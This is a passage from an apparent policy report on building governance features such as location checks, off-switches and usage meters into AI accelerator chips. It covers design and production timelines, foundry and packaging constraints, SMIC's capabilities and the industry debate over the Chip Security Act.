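Faster design would move the yearly deadline for new logic much later. If logic work took three months instead of 15, a feature could enter as late as month 21, and it would reach volume production 15 to 27 months after a decision rather than 27 to 39.

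It would shorten the 12 months after tape-out much less. One step in that period, the computation needed to prepare masks, has become 40 to 60 times faster in certain workflows, according to Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys. But the foundry still has to process the wafers, and faster computation doesn't shorten a 1,000-hour test. Jalapeño reached tape-out unusually fast, but most of its output will come about two years later.

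Wang models the effect on a whole project. In the central scenario, design becomes four times faster, verification twice as fast and the physical steps only slightly faster, which cuts the time to a qualified chip by 32%. In the 36-month example, that saves almost a year. Wang chose the inputs to illustrate the calculation and does not present the result as a forecast.

### What the published estimates count

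| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* | Within 12 months | Developing and deploying firmware licences, in the best case | Judgement, without access to the chips' internal details |
| CNAS | 18 months to 4 years | Technical work by leading companies to make the hardware secure enough | Judgement |
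| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | Adding hardware changes to all leading accelerator designs | A "rough estimate" |
| Petrie and Aarne | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Waiting for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI | Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 3 years | Developing a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | Judgement, as part of a research plan |

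CNAS's figure covers technical effort, so it may leave out some or all of the year between tape-out and volume production. The one-year lower limit that Petrie and Aarne give for integrated hardware looks too optimistic for the same reason. A company could meet it only if the feature were almost ready to tape out at the start of that year.

The hardware estimates are also not fully independent. *Near-Term Enforcement* gives two to four years for a hardware version, citing the CNAS report. Ansari cites the same report for 18 months to 4 years of development, and for a further four years until deployment is widespread enough. Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the 2025 study with Petrie. The agreement between these papers mostly reflects the judgement of a few people, none of whom had published a chip company's schedule.

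Ansari also rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use for new equipment.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Prototypes or production systems exist | Physical inspection of data centres |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, a chip registry, attestation with existing security functions |
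| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches, a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, limits on networking built into the chip |

Ansari based these ratings on published papers and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings can't reflect work that a company has kept secret. They also measure how much is known about a mechanism, not how long it would take to ship. For example, off-switches and sealed guarantee processors have the same rating, even though an off-switch could be an ordinary logic feature and a sealed guarantee processor needs a new package.

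### Replacing the chips already in use

A feature that needs new hardware doesn't affect the accelerators already in data centres. Petrie and Aarne therefore add 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacing them to the 1 to 4 years for design, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chip makers had started in December 2026, they would have finished between August 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030.

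The replacement estimate has the best evidence of the set, but it depends on continued growth. Older chips lose importance mainly because companies buy so many new ones. Suppose that total computing power doubles every year, that every new chip has the feature, and that nobody scraps an old one. The share of computing power without the feature after *t* years is then:

1 ÷ 2ᵗ

The old accelerators' share of computing power falls to 15% after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9. If computing power grew by only 50% a year, reaching the same shares would take 4.6 and 6.7 years. An agreement that slowed purchases of new accelerators would therefore also keep the old ones important for longer.

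A small share can still be a lot of computing. In this example, the old chips could still do everything they could do when the first governed accelerator shipped. They might no longer be enough to compete at the frontier, but they could repeat earlier training runs, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models than before.

An agreement that aims to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, and not just to limit the leading developers, would have to cover the old chips in some other way. Firmware licences could cover those with suitable security functions. For the rest, Petrie and Aarne suggest adding hardware after manufacture, such as a replacement network card that acts as the guarantee processor. They think firmware or retrofitted hardware could be in use within two to four years if it is easy to integrate, which they consider the main uncertainty.

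## Which chip designers, foundries and process nodes can implement each class

A replacement network card requires little from the accelerator's designer. Most other governance features require several companies to act, and any one of them can delay the others.

| Class | Accelerator designer | Supplier of circuit blocks | Foundry | Packaging plant | Server maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-only feature | Adds the hardware code and tapes out | No part, unless it sells the code | Makes the chip as usual | Works as usual | Gives licences and reports a route to the network |
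| Custom block | Fits the block into the layout | Proves the block on that node | Makes the test chips and reviews the results | Works as usual | Works as usual |
| Package feature | Adapts the contacts, the cooling and any response on the die | May supply the sensor circuit | Takes part if it also does the packaging | Builds and tests the protection | Builds any enclosure around a board or rack |
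| Process-step feature | Moves its design to the changed process | Adapts its blocks to the changed process | Develops and qualifies the step | May do some work on the back of the wafer | Works as usual |

### Who can proceed alone

A designer can add logic on any node for which the foundry supplies standard cells, and the foundry doesn't need to know what the extra gates do. Some designers share the work with another company. Broadcom has helped Google design its TPU accelerators for years and also helped OpenAI design Jalapeño. Changing such a chip may require both companies, in which case an outside party would have to trust both sets of engineers.

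A custom block is available only on process versions where a supplier has proved it. Outsiders often can't tell whether a particular accelerator uses one of those versions, because companies tend to announce only "3 nanometres". TSMC sells several 3-nanometre versions, including N3E and N3P, and a memory qualified on one still needs checks on another. A large designer can make its own blocks, as Nvidia's engineers did with their 5-nanometre PUFs, but it still depends on the foundry for test chips.

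If a circuit block is not available on the newest node, an accelerator that combines dies from different nodes can include it on a die made on an older node. For example, the designer can do this with antifuse memory if none has qualified on the newest node. The key stored in that memory would then have to cross the wires between dies, which are easier to probe than wires within a die, unless the designer moves the whole root of trust to the older-node die.

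Governance features built into the chip package need manufacturing capacity that is scarce. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes Nvidia's billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. Three weeks later, Nvidia (2026) announced more substrate agreements and an expansion of packaging at two contractors, Amkor and SPIL.

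When a packaging plant is full, time matters as much as yield. If a tamper-detecting lid added 10% to the time each package spent at the slowest step, the plant's output would fall to:

1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 91%

A designer that had planned a million accelerators would get about 909,000 and, at $30,000 each, lose about $2.7 billion in sales. Nvidia could choose to use its reserved packaging capacity for this protection, but a smaller designer would have to find a plant willing to develop it for a small order. An enclosure around a board or rack avoids the packaging bottleneck because a server maker can fit it afterward.

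Adding a process step requires the foundry's cooperation, and TSMC makes most leading accelerators. Almost all American designers would therefore need TSMC to offer a new memory layer before they could use one.

### The accelerators that matter in late 2026

For each company, the table shows a recent accelerator whose manufacture is reasonably well known, which isn't always the newest one.

| Accelerator | Foundry and node | Packaging | Documented security hardware | Not public |
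|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC, 3 nm | CoWoS, with two processor dies and HBM4 | Attestation, and encrypted links across the rack | Spare fuse space, and resistance to physical attack |
| AMD MI455X | TSMC, 2 nm and 3 nm dies | Stacked dies with HBM4 | Secure boot and attestation on earlier chips in the series | Resistance to physical attack |
| Google Ironwood TPU | Reportedly TSMC, 3 nm | Two processor dies with HBM | Titan security chips in Google's servers | The node, and most security hardware on the die |
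| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC, 3 nm | Processor dies with HBM | Nitro security chip on the server board | Security hardware on the die |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | TSMC, 3 nm | Processor with HBM | Chip-level security linked to Microsoft's cloud, described only in general terms | The design of its root of trust |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | SMIC, 7 nm class, with some dies from TSMC | Two processor dies with HBM | Little in any detail | Almost everything, including available custom blocks |

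CoWoS is TSMC's method of mounting processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer.

All six could add a logic-only feature in a later tape-out, and the share of chip area it needs is shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Rubin has 336 billion transistors. Petrie's 10,000 off-switch blocks would use 0.12% of them, compared with 0.5% on the H100. The wiring and the audit would not shrink in the same way.

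Some other designs are harder to implement on Rubin, whose memory carries 22 terabytes per second, about seven times as much as the H100's. Petrie's proposed chiplets under the memory stacks would together have to handle all of that traffic. With eight stacks, each chiplet would handle about 2.75 terabytes per second, nearly as much as the entire memory of an H100.

Nvidia has published more about its security hardware than the other five. WWT, a technology reseller, describes Nvidia's Rubin rack as the first to be covered entirely by a trusted execution environment (the isolated area that confidential computing uses). GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* overstates the protection when it says attestation ensures the system is tamper-proof, because a chip with an edited wire or a fake chip using a stolen key could still pass attestation.

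Even ordinary attestation takes some skill to use. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation reports. A new inspectorate would probably have the same difficulty.

AMD uses 2-nanometre dies, for which antifuse memory is not yet available, but the same package contains 3-nanometre dies that might hold the keys. AMD's Helios rack follows Open Rack Wide, a published specification from Meta, so different server makers could build an enclosure to common dimensions. The specification does not make the rack resistant to tampering.

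Google, Amazon and Microsoft have the most freedom to add governance features. They design accelerators, specify the servers and run the data centres, so they don't need to persuade a customer to accept a new chip or enclosure. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two sources with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security.

This freedom is a problem for verification because Google can be both the firm that signs the TPU firmware and the firm under inspection, whereas a cloud company that uses Nvidia's chips does not sign their firmware. A usage meter controlled by TPU firmware would therefore give a regulator little protection against Google unless someone else had to approve the firmware. The same applies to Amazon and Microsoft with their own chips. A rule aimed only at chip sales would also miss many of these accelerators, because the designer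 keeps them. They are too numerous to leave out. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reports that Google and Amazon lead the deployment of servers with custom AI chips.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives to TSMC

Samsung makes processors, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packages, so it is a natural candidate to develop Petrie's memory chiplet because it wouldn't first have to persuade a separate memory company. Its 8-nanometre MRAM process could also produce a small companion chip for storing a count. Samsung has fewer customers for large accelerators than TSMC, but in 2025 Tesla agreed to buy its AI6 chips from Samsung in a deal worth about $16.5 billion.

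Intel designs chips, makes wafers and does advanced packaging, so it could combine several classes of feature in-house. It has already sold signed licences for processor functions and shipped a tamper detector. But it doesn't make the wafers for any of the six accelerators in the table. In 2024, Amazon agreed to have Intel make a networking chip for AI systems on Intel's 18A process. Trying a new security block on that chip would cost less than trying it on a flagship accelerator.

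To make the same governed chip at several foundries, a designer would need new custom blocks for each one. Antifuse memory for TSMC's N3P and N2, Samsung's 2-nanometre process and Intel 18A would need four layouts and four sets of test silicon. An agreement that specified one supplier's block could therefore limit every designer to the foundries where that block exists.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

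Chip designers can build on Caliptra, a shared root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022. Those four are among the six companies in the table, but their participation doesn't show that a particular accelerator contains Caliptra.

Caliptra's open-source code, which a designer can download in a day, is mostly ordinary logic. The company building it into a chip has to supply the SRAM, the fuses and a physical source of randomness for its own node, and it can wait more than a year for the fuses, which serve as permanent memory.

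Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan with partners in 2019. Its first design, Earl Grey, is a complete security chip that Nuvoton manufactures for uses such as Google's Chromebooks. Earl Grey has flash memory on the die, so it could not move unchanged to a leading logic process. A later version, Darjeeling, leaves out the flash and is meant to sit inside a larger chip.

OpenTitan is designed with more attention to physical attacks. Two copies of its processor core run the same instructions, and the chip raises an alarm if their outputs differ. It also scrambles the contents of its memories. Analogue sensors can trigger other alarms, and the chip can respond by erasing secrets. The public files omit the layouts of the sensors, flash and one-time programmable memory because these layouts belong to suppliers or depend on a foundry's confidential rules. The files instead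 include models that let engineers simulate the rest of the chip.

For a governance chip, OpenTitan is therefore the better source of defences against disturbances, while Caliptra is easier to fit into an accelerator. Anyone can inspect either design's published code for mistakes, but neither project can prove that a finished die matches that code. The unpublished blocks are the ones that store keys and detect attacks.

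### Whether SMIC could make equivalent features

Huawei's accelerators rely on SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. SMIC's N+2 process is comparable to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. Its later N+3 process, which appeared in a Huawei phone chip in late 2025, produces denser circuits than N+2 but less dense ones than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC publishes very little about either process, so some answers below are inferences.

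| Feature | SMIC's older nodes | N+2 and N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence checks and volatile counters | Possible with standard cells | Possible with standard cells |
| One-time programmable memory | Available from suppliers | Some form probably exists, but no public list shows which |
| SRAM PUF | Possible | Probably possible, with no published error rates |
| On-die rewritable memory | Flash at 55 nm, and RRAM samples at 40 nm in 2017 | None announced |
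| Tamper-responsive package | Possible in principle | Possible in principle, with no published example on an accelerator |

The inference about one-time programmable memory is based on phones that Huawei has sold since 2023 with processors made on SMIC's N+2 process. A modern phone processor needs permanent, device-specific values for secure boot and encryption, so Huawei and SMIC must have some way to store them. A key can therefore probably survive without power, but this evidence doesn't establish how well the key would resist being read with an electron microscope or how many bits the memory can hold.

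Foreign suppliers can't easily fill the gaps. The United States restricts exports to both Huawei and SMIC, and Taiwan added both to its own control list in 2025. Synopsys and eMemory would need permission to develop a block for N+3. Caliptra and OpenTitan are easier to obtain because their code is public and US rules generally don't restrict published designs.

SMIC's lower yield is not much of an obstacle to extra logic. In the simple yield model, a small increase in area lowers the yield by that increase times the natural logarithm of one over the yield. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI chips near 40%. For a die 0.5% larger, the relative loss is:

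0.5% × ln(1 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.46%

Even at a 20% yield, the loss would be only 0.8%, so an embedded off-switch would be nearly as cheap for Huawei as for Nvidia, not counting design work.

Export controls could prevent SMIC from adding a new process step, since it might need foreign equipment to add a memory layer or a copper wire in the back of the wafer. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to limit China's access to the most critical chipmaking machines and parts. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, overstated China's dependence when he said it can't make its own chips without such tools and probably won't be able to for years. SMIC already makes chips, but largely with imported machines. An agreement that required on-die MRAM might force the United States to choose between helping SMIC improve its process and excusing Huawei from the rule.

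A logic-only requirement avoids that choice, as does a separate governance chip on an older node, such as 28 nanometres, where both China and other countries have factories and permanent memory. Inspectors can also image the older node's larger features more easily. But the governance chip would sit outside the accelerator die, so the parties would need an enclosure to stop the owner from cutting the wires between the two chips.

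### Why each side may distrust the other's chips

Nvidia's location software has deepened China's suspicion that American chips contain hidden controls, according to The Decoder. An off-switch would make that suspicion partly true. A Chinese auditor who approved the published code would still have to trust a chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese foundry made.

Buyers elsewhere may share the concern. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons for location checks, but argues that a mandate would make American chips look like tools of the US government.

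American inspectors would worry about Ascend chips because the designer, foundry and packaging plant would all answer to the government under inspection. SMIC could make approved chips from one set of masks and unrestricted chips from another, and only the approved chips would appear in the register. To detect this, inspectors would have to count wafers and masks inside the factory, which SMIC may be no more willing to allow than TSMC would be.

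The Ascend 910C shows why the count has to start at the foundry. TSMC unknowingly made large numbers of Ascend processor dies for an intermediary before it stopped the shipments in 2024, and teardowns later found TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators. A register based on sales by the named designer would have missed them because the order was in the intermediary's name.

Moving production to a neutral country would be difficult. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the only other foundries at the leading nodes, and each is based in the United States or one of its close partners, so China has no reason to regard them as neutral.

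A more balanced arrangement would pair each accelerator with two guarantee processors, one from each side. Each usage report would need both processors' signatures, so neither government could forge one alone. Each government could make its processor in its own factories on an older node. But if the processors could also stop the accelerator, the veto problem of shared licences would return, and a fault in either processor would look like sabotage. Limiting them to reports would remove the veto, but it would also rule out any enforcement after the agreement broke down.

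### What industry says is feasible

The public argument in 2026 was almost entirely about location. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026) objects that the mandates are untested and potentially infeasible, and warns that costly, unproven security features could reduce trust in American chips abroad. The statement is short and gives no engineering evidence. Its phrase "potentially infeasible" refers to mechanisms on the chip and is a weaker objection than "infeasible".

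The bill doesn't require a mechanism of that kind. The version that lawmakers advanced on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) came after the association's statement. Under the text Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department could choose site audits instead of an on-chip mechanism. The first requirement takes effect within a year and covers only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Accelerator designers would not have to add a circuit or a new package to meet it.

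The association represents companies that would bear the costs. Some supporters also have interests. The OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) reports an endorsement from six technology-tracking firms, which might gain customers.

In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November, Representative Foster recalled Nvidia's private reaction to chip tracking as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The magazine said this went further than Nvidia's public statements, and Nvidia did not respond to its requests for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and this is only his recollection of the conversation. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based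 location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already work on the H100.

Better evidence comes from Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 for monitoring chips across data centres. Customers could choose to install the software, which uses the confidential computing features already on the chip (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

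Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia presented the same tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a technology to combat smuggling. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls and made the change a day before its chief executive was due to face Congress. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, so industry can no longer call location software untested. That number is still small compared with the estimated 450,000 or more chips smuggled in two years. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

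Chip companies can add location software to existing accelerators and run it at scale, but this doesn't show that they can protect a governance function from physical attack. The software may itself need that protection, because a chip proves its location by answering with its own key. Someone who extracted the key could answer from a computer near the approved data centre while the accelerator ran elsewhere. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the bill doesn't specify how to verify location if an attacker has compromised the chip's trusted execution environment. The same draft postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

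No accelerator designer has publicly made a comparable claim about tamper-responsive hardware. The association's term "untested" describes a sealed, kilowatt-class accelerator much better than location software.
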